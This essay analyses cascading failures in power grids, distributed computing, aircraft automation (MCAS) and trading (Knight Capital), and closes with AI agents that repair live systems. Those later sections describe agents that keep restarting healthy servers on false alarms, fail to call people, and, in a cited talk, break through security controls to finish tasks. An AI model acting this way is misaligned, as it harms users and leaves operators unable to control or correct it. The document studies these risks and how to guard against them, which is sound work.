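# Cascading failure in autonomous AI systems: how a system amplifies harm, and how to stop it

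## Finding where protection and recovery can spread a fault: power grids and computing services

A cascading failure is a chain of failures in which each one makes further failures more likely or more severe. It can begin with a small fault, which grows when one part's response to it ends up affecting that same part, or another like it. Engineers call this a feedback loop. System diagrams rarely show these loops because they show what the parts do when everything works. Finding them means asking, for each part, what it does when its neighbour fails and which parts then take on the load the neighbour was carrying or absorbing, such as electric current or customer requests. If that load pushes another part closer to failure, the same two questions apply to that part. The chain of effects is a loop if it leads back to the condition it started from and makes that condition worse.

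Protection and recovery are the first places to look for ways a fault could spread, because they are how a system responds to failure. Designers usually test these responses on one part at a time. They work in those tests but can still spread a fault between parts. It also helps to record the threshold that triggers each response and how long the response takes. If a response causes further failures that trigger it again, the length of each cycle determines whether a person can intervene.

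### Load that shifts: North America, 14 August 2003

On the afternoon of August 14, 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with an estimated 50 million people. Some places in the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the day from relay records, telephone transcripts and computer models of the grid.

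The trouble in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, began with a computer fault unrelated to load. Shortly after 14:14, the alarm software stalled while processing a single event, and new data overflowed its buffers. At 14:41 the server that hosted it failed, and every program on it moved automatically to a backup server, as FirstEnergy had arranged. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and saw that all its processes were running, but they did not check with the operators whether the alarms were working again. The alarms were still down, and the system had no separate alarm to alert anyone to that.

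This is propagation, the passing of a fault from one part to another. When the main server fails, the backup takes over whatever was running there, including any faults. The question about neighbours would have exposed this. The fault prevented people who might have stepped in from doing so, although it did not overload any power lines.

At 15:05, Harding-Chamberlin, a 345-kilovolt line feeding Cleveland from the south, touched a tree while carrying 44% of its rating. Relays, which detect short circuits and open a line's circuit breakers, disconnected it. This was the right response because current was flowing to ground. But Cleveland was still using as much electricity, so the current moved to other lines. A line that carries more current heats up, expands and hangs lower. Hanna-Juniper took on the most additional current, and at 15:32 it touched a tree at 88% of its rating. Its loss raised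 the load on a third line, Star-South Canton, from an estimated 82% to 120% of its normal rating. Ten minutes later that line also went out, at 93% of FirstEnergy's higher emergency rating.

The task force found that all three lines failed within their operating limits, and that trees had grown into space the utility should have kept clear. Shifted current made the next contact likelier by adding to the sag, but contact also depended on the neglected trees, so the loop was fairly weak at this stage. If someone had cut the trees back, Hanna-Juniper would probably have carried its 88% load through the afternoon.

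The lower-voltage 138-kilovolt lines had much less spare capacity. Sixteen of them eventually failed, many after sagging onto something below. One, Dale-West Canton, carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for about 20 minutes. When it failed at 16:05:55, power shifted back to Sammis-Star, the last 345-kilovolt path into northern Ohio from the south-east. Sammis-Star disconnected two seconds later, although it had no short circuit.

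The reason lies in what its relay measured. An impedance relay divides the voltage on a line by the current:

Z = V / I

In a short circuit, the current surges and the voltage collapses, so Z, the ratio of voltage to current, falls steeply and the relay trips (automatically disconnects) the line. A heavy overload at low voltage also lowers Z. The task force's model put the voltage at the Star substation at 90.8% of normal and the current at 120% of the line's rating, so Z had dropped to about 76% (0.908/1.2) of its value at full voltage and rated current. Most relay settings would not trip the line at that level. But this relay, which the task force said "operated as it was designed to do," also had a "zone 3" element, a backup that covers faults well beyond the far end of the line if the relays there fail. To reach that far, it has to trip at a higher Z. An overload on the relay's own line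 can then produce the same reading as a distant short circuit, and the relay trips the line after a second or two.

When neighbouring lines fail, that relay disconnects a working line, and the load shifts to other lines. Relays there with similar settings make the same calculation with more current and less voltage. Another thirteen important lines tripped in under five minutes, through zone 3 operation or zone 2 elements that engineers had set to reach as far. The gaps between losses of major lines shrank unevenly. The next 345-kilovolt line went out three minutes after Sammis-Star, another seven seconds later, and another a minute and a half after that. Lines in Michigan then went out tenths of a second apart. By 16:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

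The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. It found that power flows settled again after each of the early losses, and estimated that a line without a zone 3 trip might have stayed in service for another 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. That could have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to notice and deliberately cut off some customers. The Task Force acknowledged that no model could determine exactly how long they would have had, and the overloaded lines would eventually have failed if nobody acted.

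Disconnection also ended the cascade. Once the north-east had separated from the rest of the eastern grid, it could no longer draw power through lines elsewhere to cover its shortage, and most of the systems to the south and west stayed up. The argument against zone 3 relays therefore doesn't apply to all automatic protection. Disconnecting a line spreads the fault when the load shifts to other lines already near their limits, but a disconnection that leaves no path for the load contains it. Customers on the side that is short of power may still lose their supply.

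### Protection that removes the remedy: Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The loop that blacked out Spain and Portugal ran through voltage instead of current, and the voltage was too high.

Operators of an alternating-current grid control voltage largely through reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of lines and machines without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Lines that carry little current add to the surplus, so voltage tends to be high on a lightly loaded grid.

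ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a 49-member expert panel to investigate. Its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) explains that Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed in a constant ratio to the power they produced. A plant that absorbed 20 units of reactive power while producing 100 megawatts would absorb 10 units at 50 megawatts and none at zero, whatever the voltage. When such a plant disconnects, the job of holding voltage down falls on conventional power stations and on shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. Several of the power stations were giving less support than the rules expected, and grid staff switched the reactors by hand.

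By noon the grid had little margin. Power oscillated across it from 12:03 and again from 12:19. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, both of which raised the voltage. The voltage had also dipped during the oscillations, and staff had disconnected some reactors (equipment that lowers voltage) to hold it up. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

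Then the voltage rose quickly. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts and absorbed less reactive power as a result, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the 472-page report. The rest of the sequence took less than half a minute:

- At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection tripped a transformer near Granada, and 355 megawatts of generation went with it.
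- At 12:33:16 the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz.
- At 12:33:17 another 928 megawatts went, spread over Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.
- At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and two seconds later the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco were open.

Each disconnection removed some of the absorption that had been holding the voltage down, so the voltage rose and the next plants reached their limits. Rooftop solar panels created a second loop. Some of them also switched off because of high voltage, so households drew more power from the transmission grid. The changed flows left lines in parts of that grid more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage again. Neither transmission nor distribution operators could observe most of these small systems, so a search limited to equipment the operators could monitor would have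 missed this loop.

Spain's voltage limits made matters worse because they left little or no margin between the highest voltage allowed on the grid and the voltage at which generators could lawfully disconnect. The rules let the 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts for short periods, compared with the usual European ceiling of 420, but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. The panel also found that many plants had protection settings that departed from the requirements. Some were set low enough to disconnect the plant early, and some had no delay to let a brief spike pass.

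More than 50 million people lost power. The trade site Digital Substation gives the lost load as 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, all that the two mainland systems were supplying. The automatic schemes that cut off customers when generation falls short worked as designed and could not stop the collapse, because they respond to falling frequency, and the generators were leaving on high voltage. Cutting off customers can even lighten the lines and raise the voltage further. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) notes that such schemes have sometimes done so. (EPRI is an American research institute. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own power plants in Spain, paid for the review, and they have an interest in whether blame falls on the plants or on the grid operator.)

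The panel's factual report, published in October 2025, could not explain one step in this reconstruction, the two trips near Badajoz at 12:33:16. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that instruments recorded 435.4 kilovolts at the time of one of them. The panel warned that the loss of generation might already have affected this reading, so the high voltage could have been an effect of the trip rather than its cause. The final report treats the whole series as overvoltage disconnections. The panel's simulations are probably better evidence for the loop, because larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in them. More inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal in step with the rest of Europe.

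There had been warnings before that day. EPRI describes frequent disconnections of generators and customers because of high voltage, and reads them as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. In each case, part of the feedback loop ran and then happened to stop. The panel now recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal running, which seems an easy way to find loops that nobody has mapped. The official scale for grid incidents would not have helped much. The panel's final report records that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10% above its nominal value for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it leaves out the excess that blacked out two countries.

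ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind in continental Europe. The panel also found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, so the mechanism was less new than "first of its kind" suggests.

### Retries: how one request becomes 64

When a computing service's request to another service fails, it normally sends the request again. Lost messages and brief delays are common in any network, and a second attempt usually succeeds, so programmers build retries into almost everything.

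An AI agent (an AI model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and observes the results) might look up a customer's record through a tool, which queries a records service, which queries a database. If the database stops answering, the agent, the tool and the service each make up to four attempts, the original and three retries.

1. The records service sends its query four times and then reports failure to the tool.
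2. The tool treats that as one failed attempt and makes three more. Each sets off four queries to the database, which makes 4 × 4 = 16.
3. The agent treats the tool's failure as one failed attempt and also makes three more. Each sets off 16 queries, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

In general, making *a* attempts at each of *n* layers multiplies one request by *aⁿ*. Four attempts at each of three layers can produce 64 requests without anyone choosing that number, and the people who maintain each layer may never learn of it because they see only a modest limit of four. ACM Queue describes a real example in which a file system (HDFS) depends on a coordination service (ZooKeeper), and both depend on the internet's naming system. Each of the three has its own timeouts and retries.

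Retries look harmless in testing because 64 is the figure for total failure. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt on the database fails, and assume for simplicity that attempts fail independently and that only the database is at fault. The second attempt happens only if the first fails, the third only if the first two fail, and so on up to a maximum of *N*. The average number of attempts per request is then

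1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*^(*N*−1) = (1 − *p*^*N*) / (1 − *p*)

with *N* = 4 if only one layer retries and *N* = 64 if all three do.

| Chance that one attempt fails | Average attempts, one layer retrying | Average attempts, three layers retrying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 3.44 | 9.99 |
| 99% | 3.94 | 47.4 |
| 100% | 4 | 64 |

When one attempt in ten fails, a single layer of retries is enough to cut the requests that finally fail to one in ten thousand, and the two extra layers add almost no traffic. But when the database is failing almost every attempt, the retries raise its traffic to 47 times the normal level, just when it is least able to handle the load.

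One request reaches the database at most 64 times, and if the extra attempts did the database no harm, the load would not grow further. But *p* depends on the load, which creates a feedback loop. More attempts lengthen the queue, a longer queue makes more attempts fail, and failed attempts lead to more attempts.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

Such a loop often continues after the database recovers. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson and colleagues (2021) drew on years of running very large services to describe outages that persist after their trigger is gone, which they called metastable failures. They observed that the root cause is often a feature added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

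A small calculation shows how a system gets stuck. Suppose a database receives 600 requests a second and can answer 1,000, in order of arrival. A caller that gets no answer within one second retries immediately, making up to four attempts in total. Only one layer of the system retries.

If the database stops for half a second, 300 requests pile up. Each is answered in less than a second, so nobody retries, and the spare capacity of 400 requests a second clears the backlog in three quarters of a second.

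If the database stops for five seconds, retries keep it overloaded after it restarts. In the first second, 600 requests arrive. In the next, 600 new requests arrive together with 600 retries. The rate climbs through 1,800 to 2,400 attempts a second and stays there, because every request now produces all four attempts. When the database restarts, 8,400 attempts are waiting. It works through them at full speed, but every answer arrives after the caller's one-second limit. A late answer counts as a failure, so callers keep sending 2,400 attempts a second to a database that can handle 1,000, and the queue grows. The original fault is over, but the database is using all its capacity to produce answers that nobody can use.

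To get out of this state, demand has to fall below 250 requests a second, a quarter of capacity, although the same database was handling 600 without strain moments earlier. With three layers of retries it has to fall below about 15. (A database that threw away requests whose callers had left would escape the trap. Many do not.)

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) calls a system stable when its load is low enough that it recovers from any temporary overload on its own, and vulnerable when it can handle its load as long as nothing disturbs it. The system in the example is stable below 250 requests a second and vulnerable from 250 up to 1,000. Vulnerability comes in degrees, and whether a system fails depends on how close it is to its limit and on the size and length of the disturbance, as with the half-second and five-second stops above.

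Companies run in the vulnerable state on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90% of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. And if the cache refills only from answers that arrive in time, the overwhelmed database cannot refill it. Asking the two questions reveals this problem almost at once, because the database takes on the cache's load when the cache fails, and the cache needs the database to recover.

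To find out how common such failures are, the same researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, which brought the total to 22 failures at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade belonged to the class, and a similar lingering overload lengthened Amazon's outage of October 2025. In the public cases:

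- Engineers' mistakes, such as a faulty configuration or a hidden bug, set off about 45%.
- Spikes in load figured in about 35%, and 45% had more than one trigger.
- Retries kept more than half of them going.
- Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and the longest lasted over three days.
- In more than 55%, engineers reduced the load directly in order to recover.

With about 20 cases, a shift of one or two incidents would change these shares noticeably. Companies also publish reports mainly on severe outages, and the researchers had to use their judgement where a report was vague about what had sustained the failure. The survey shows that the pattern is real and occurs at companies of all sizes, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a typical service will suffer it.

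Bronson and colleagues had written mostly about surges of work, but Huang and colleagues found that a loss of capacity can start the failure without a surge, and that reduced capacity can also keep it going. At Twitter, the cause was garbage collection, in which a running program clears memory it no longer needs. Under heavy load, more unfinished work sits in memory, so clearing takes more of the processor's time, requests finish more slowly, and even more of them sit in memory. This loop doesn't need retries, so an engineer who looked only for them would miss it.

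On his engineering blog, Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper by Bronson and colleagues but thought it "overstates its case for novelty", since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems. His criticism seems fair, and the 2003 blackout is some evidence for it. Computing lacked a way to find the feedback loops before they ran. Bronson and colleagues called the design of systems that withstand unknown metastable failures an open problem. Later work has concentrated on prediction. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposed a simple model to tell whether a given system can get stuck, and *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combined queueing theory with simulators and emulated services for the same purpose.

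### The loops compared

A power line that has tripped carries no current until something reconnects it, so a grid cascade runs out of parts to disconnect and ends within minutes. Programs that retry stay connected, so their loop can continue for as long as the demand lasts. In the table below, the grid times are the gaps between major losses in 2003 and 2025, and the computing times depend on settings that an engineer can look up.

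| Loop | Trigger | Response | What returns to the start | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted current, Ohio 2003 | A line touches a tree | Relays disconnect it and its current moves to other lines | More heat and sag on the next line | 26 minutes, then 10 |
| Overload that resembles a short circuit, 2003 | High current at low voltage | A zone 3 relay disconnects a working line | Higher current and lower voltage at other relays | 3 minutes at first, later tenths of a second |
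| Overvoltage, Spain 2025 | Voltage passes a plant's limit | Protection disconnects the plant | Less absorption of reactive power, so higher voltage | 19 seconds, then about 1 |
| Retries | A database slows or stops | Callers repeat their requests | A longer queue and more late answers | One timeout, often about a second |
| Empty cache | The cache fails | All requests go to the database | Answers come too late to refill the cache | One database query or timeout |
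| Garbage collection | A surge in load or a loss of capacity | The program spends more time clearing memory | Slower work, so more of it sits in memory | One round of clearing |

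## Finding where a controller acts on a false picture: aircraft, trading and automated repair

The zone 3 relay that disconnected the Sammis-Star line in 2003 measured voltage and current correctly, but the readings matched those of a distant short circuit that did not exist. The relay acted once, whereas many automatic systems, called controllers, keep acting until a measurement returns to its target. When the measurement is wrong, a controller that works as designed can keep pushing a healthy system away from safety.

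How far a controller pushes a system off course depends on the kind of error in its reading. A thermostat whose thermometer reads 5 degrees low makes the room 5 degrees too warm, and then the heater switches off. If the thermometer is stuck at 10 degrees, the heater never switches off. The search therefore starts with the reading behind each automatic action. It helps to ask what the controller would do if that reading stayed wrong, how much its actions could add up to, and whether anything independent of that reading would stop it.

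### Windup: a false picture in the controller's memory

A controller with a perfect sensor can still go wrong because of what it has stored. Take a cruise control set to 100 km/h, which works out the throttle position from this formula:

throttle (%) = 50 + 10*e* + 0.5*S*

Here *e* is the target speed minus the actual speed, and *S* is a running total of *e*, updated every second. On a flat road, 50% throttle holds the car at a steady speed. The running total (an integral, in calculus) corrects for gentle slopes, where the first two terms alone would leave the car permanently a little below its target speed. *S* grows as long as the car is too slow, so the throttle opens a little further until the car reaches the target.

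Now the car reaches a hill so steep that it can do only 90 km/h with the throttle fully open. The formula immediately gives 150%, but the throttle can open only to 100%. Because *e* stays at 10, *S* grows by 10 every second. After a minute, *S* is about 600 and the formula gives 50 + 100 + 300 = 450%.

Then the road levels out. Suppose full throttle now adds 1 km/h every second. The car is back at 100 km/h after ten seconds, but by then *S* has grown to 650 and the command is still 375%. *S* falls only while the car is above its target speed, so the throttle stays fully open until the car is doing 119 km/h, and the speed peaks at about 120. The car then needs nearly half a minute to come back within 5 km/h of its target. The speedometer was right throughout, but *S* had accumulated a minute of shortfall that no amount of throttle could have removed, which is called integrator windup.

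The standard fix is to stop adding to *S* while the actuator (the part that carries out the command) is at its limit and the error would push it further. In the example, *S* then stays close to zero on the hill, the throttle starts to close at about 95 km/h, and the car overshoots by less than 1 km/h. Another common method, back-calculation, reduces *S* in proportion to the gap between the formula's output and what the actuator delivered. Both methods require information about what the actuator did, which a controller that only issues commands doesn't have.

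### A correction that re-armed the fault: Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after it took off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had a new automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned. The final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), sets out second by second what MCAS and the pilots did.

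MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS lowered the nose when the measured angle was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off. It did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

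An engineer had replaced the left sensor the day before, and the new one read about 21° too high. It still responded to the aircraft's movements, but because it was always wrong by the same amount, its reading could return to normal only when the nose was far too low. At one point the left sensor gave 18° and the right one −3°. An alert should have told the pilots that the two disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

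At low speed, a single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, at about 0.27° a second. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switch on the control wheel, but using the switch also reset MCAS. If the reading was still high five seconds after the reset, MCAS lowered the nose again. Each command was limited in size, but MCAS could repeat them indefinitely. The designers assumed that pilots would always use the switch long enough to undo the whole movement.

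After the pilots retracted the flaps for the last time, the flight recorder registered at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. For over five minutes, the captain mostly offset the automatic commands. When MCAS trimmed the nose down for six seconds, for example, the captain would trim it up for seven. The captain then handed control to the first officer without saying how much trimming had been needed to counter MCAS. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units on the trim scale, where a lower number means more nose-down.

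| Time (UTC) | Command | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 23:31:15 | MCAS, nose down for 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up for 1 | 2.9 |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 23:31:27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
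| 23:31:43 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer trimmed for two more seconds, MCAS came on again at 23:31:53, and the recording ended a second later. Each time, MCAS had returned about five seconds after the first officer released the switch. The first officer was also pulling on the control column, at one point with 103 pounds of force, but could not hold the aircraft's altitude.

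On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column cut off nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS has to lower the nose when a pilot is pulling it up. Adding MCAS therefore also removed a safeguard that might have stopped the loop.

KNKT lists three ways the pilots could have countered MCAS. They could have trimmed all the way back every time it activated, switched off the stabiliser's electric motor and turned the trim wheel by hand, or stopped using the trim switch, because MCAS would move the stabiliser again only after the switch reset it. The last option must have been almost impossible to guess for a crew that did not know MCAS existed.

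Boeing had tested an unwanted MCAS command in a simulator, but only at 0.6°, the limit for high speed. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated commands but judged them no worse than a single one because pilots would correct each one with trim. Boeing also followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 pulled on the column in under two seconds, but first used the trim switch after ten seconds.

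The same fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight. That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, then switched off the motor and landed safely, so the loop did not have to be fatal. But the captain's written report did not mention that they had switched off the motor, or that a stall warning had run throughout the flight. KNKT also criticises the maintenance work and the coordination between the two pilots of flight 610. These failings help to explain why nobody stopped MCAS, but MCAS turned one bad sensor into a dive by repeating its command. Unlike the cruise control, which went wrong because it stored too much of the past, MCAS stored too little and treated its 26th command like its first.

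A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019 after another false angle-of-attack reading. After the Indonesian report came out, Boeing described a redesign in which MCAS acts only if both sensors agree, acts only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter with the column. The second and third changes would help even if both sensors were wrong in the same way.

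### Orders that were never filled: Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost over $460 million because a program had no record of what it had already done. The account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, begins years earlier. (Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.)

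Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until they had filled it. Power Peg, an old function in the router, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the router, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders continuously because it had lost its counter. Another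 part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, nearly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

As far as the SEC's order shows, the harm at first grew steadily instead of accelerating, because there was no feedback loop in which more trades caused more orders. Then, in one attempted repair, Knight's staff spread the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The new code was the obvious thing to suspect on its first morning in use, and undoing the latest change is often the right thing to try. But flagged orders were still coming in, and without the new code they started Power Peg on those servers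 too. The SEC gives no figure for how much of the loss this caused.

Knight had other information it could have acted on. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing and could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight's monitoring tool displayed the router's output, but the firm had no procedure for halting the router when that output made no sense.

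Nine months earlier, a Knight trading desk had left test data in use after a weekend exercise and quoted prices from it on Monday morning. Acting on that false picture cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask which of its other programs might trade on bad data. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a market access rule adopted in November 2010, six months after that year's flash crash.

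### The same pattern in AI agents that repair live systems

Companies have begun to let AI agents repair computing services while customers are using them. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of such agents, observes that once an agent proposes repairs it becomes part of a control loop, and the danger shifts from a wrong answer to a "wrong change at the wrong time". An ordinary repair can be such a change. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts work in progress and a rollback (a return to an earlier version) that removes capacity just as demand rises.

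Suppose ten servers share 750 requests a second, and each can handle 100. The program that checks their health breaks because its password has expired, and it reports all ten as failing. An agent restarts one server, which takes four minutes. A minute later the alarm has not cleared, so the agent restarts the next one, and so on.

- After the first restart, nine servers remain, with a capacity of 900. No customer notices.
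- Two minutes in, three servers are down and capacity is 700, so some requests fail.
- A minute later capacity is 600, and one request in five fails. It stays that way, because each server that comes back is matched by another that goes down.

By now the alarm is true, so an engineer who joins finds failing requests, an alarm about failing servers and an agent restarting the servers, which looks like a repair in progress. If callers retry, the load also rises.

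Windup can happen in automated repair too. Suppose an agent finds a service slow and orders 20 more servers, which take ten minutes to start. If it checks every minute and orders another 20 each time the service is still slow, it will have ordered 200 by the time the first ones arrive. As with the cruise control, the fix is to subtract the servers already on their way from each new order. A running total would also have helped MCAS, and a working one would have stopped Power Peg.

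Mistakes like Knight's failed repair may become more common. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on how Google uses AI to keep its services running, warns that rollbacks get riskier as AI speeds up programming. Dozens of other changes may have followed the faulty one, so returning to the last good version can remove fixes that the service now depends on. The paper suggests switching off only the faulty feature, or having AI write a new fix quickly.

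### Should an agent answer the alarm first?

Most companies that run online services keep engineers on call, ready to respond to an alarm at any hour. On 21 August 2026 the software developer Boris Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argued that agents should take over as first responders and call a person only when they are stuck. Companies set their alarm thresholds high, on this account, because waking an engineer is expensive, and so they ignore small signs of trouble. An agent could look into thousands of weak signals, dismiss the false alarms with reasons, and hand over the difficult cases with the evidence already collected. Tane also points out that agents now write so much code that the time people need to work out what broke limits how fast a team can go. (Tane is building a product for this purpose.)

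Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein treats an on-call agent as control automation, like the systems on an aircraft, because keeping a service healthy means taking control actions. A controller has to be complex to handle many situations, and that complexity makes its behaviour harder to predict when something goes wrong. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about the rare one they cannot fix, where they try anyway, make it worse, and bring in people late. Those people would have to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents were still making more, and Hochstein can "even imagine the humans fighting the agents".

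Hochstein is making a forecast and gives no example of an on-call agent that has done this. The post cites as evidence an OpenAI conference talk about agents that broke through security controls to finish their tasks. The talk shows that agents can do things nobody expected, but it isn't about outages. Lion Air 610 is probably the better precedent for people fighting a controller, and MCAS was a far simpler program than any AI agent.

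Tane's and Hochstein's positions are closer than their titles suggest. Hochstein's forecast is about agents that can act without asking, while Tane wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although the plan also allows for automatic fixes. As a first step, Tane advises giving an agent read access only. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of incidents with coding agents, supports that caution. Tasks that changed something accounted for the vast majority of severe incidents, and read-only tasks were comparatively safe.

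Google already uses such an agent, called AI Operator, as the first responder to some alarms, and it has handled thousands of incidents. It carries out repairs by itself in minor incidents and needs a person's approval for critical operations. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that run parts of a large cloud provider's network. They resolve over 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds, in minutes instead of hours. Fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary, and none of these affected customers. This is good evidence that agents can handle routine faults. It is weaker evidence about Hochstein's incident, because Malik reports that new and unusual failures still need people, and doesn't give the number of incidents, which we would need to judge how often a rare one might occur. The unnecessary repairs also matter, because a controller makes such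 repairs when its picture of the system is false. At a rate of 4%, a company with 1,000 automatic repairs a month would make 40 unnecessary ones, and would depend on its other safeguards to keep them all harmless.

The disagreement is about whether an agent can tell that it is stuck. AI Operator calls someone when it finds no explanation, but an agent with a convincing wrong explanation has no reason to call anyone. When a repair does not clear the alarm, AI Operator investigates again and looks for a different repair. That is sensible if the alarm is right, but if it is wrong, every further repair changes a healthy system. Unlike MCAS, an agent can look for a second source of information. Before restarting ten servers, for example, a capable agent might well check whether any customer was getting errors.

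Safeguards outside the agent help with this. At Google, a separate program checks spare capacity before it allows a repair, whoever requested it. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) proposes testing each repair on a copy of the system first, on the grounds that an unchecked repair can do more damage than the original failure. Such a test would catch a harmful restart, but it might miss a mistaken diagnosis if the copy is built from the same false readings.

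Google's plan seems weakest where it relies on people as the last safeguard. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it counterproductive to preserve manual repair skills artificially, and want engineers to design the limits on agents instead. They also give engineers an emergency control that pauses every agent during a catastrophic outage. Engineers who used it would then have to repair by hand a system that the agents had failed to fix, with less practice than engineers have today.

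Tane suggests a two-week trial in which an agent writes up one noisy alarm every time it goes off, and engineers count how often they reached a conclusion the agent missed. This is an easy way to test whether the agent can handle routine alarms, but two weeks of a familiar alarm are unlikely to include the kind of incident Hochstein has in mind. A team would learn more by also deliberately feeding the agent a false reading and counting how many repairs it attempts before it calls someone.

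## Calculating whether a fault will grow or die out

Finding a feedback loop does not show whether it is dangerous. Many loops weaken a disturbance on every trip, and it fades before anyone notices. What matters is the loop gain, *g*, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies the disturbance. If *x*(*t*) is the size of the disturbance after *t* trips, then

*x*(*t* + 1) = *g* · *x*(*t*)

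so after *t* trips it is *gᵗ* times its original size. Suppose a brief fault leaves 100 extra requests waiting at a service.

| Trips round the loop | Extra requests, *g* = 0.9 | Extra requests, *g* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 161 |
| 10 | 35 | 259 |
| 20 | 12 | 673 |

After one trip the queues hold 90 and 110 extra requests, which would be hard to tell apart in ordinary traffic. After twenty, one queue holds 55 times as many extra requests as the other. With a gain of 1.1 the disturbance doubles about every seven trips. That is seven seconds if a trip takes one second and almost half an hour if it takes four minutes, so the time available to respond depends as much on the length of a trip as on the gain.

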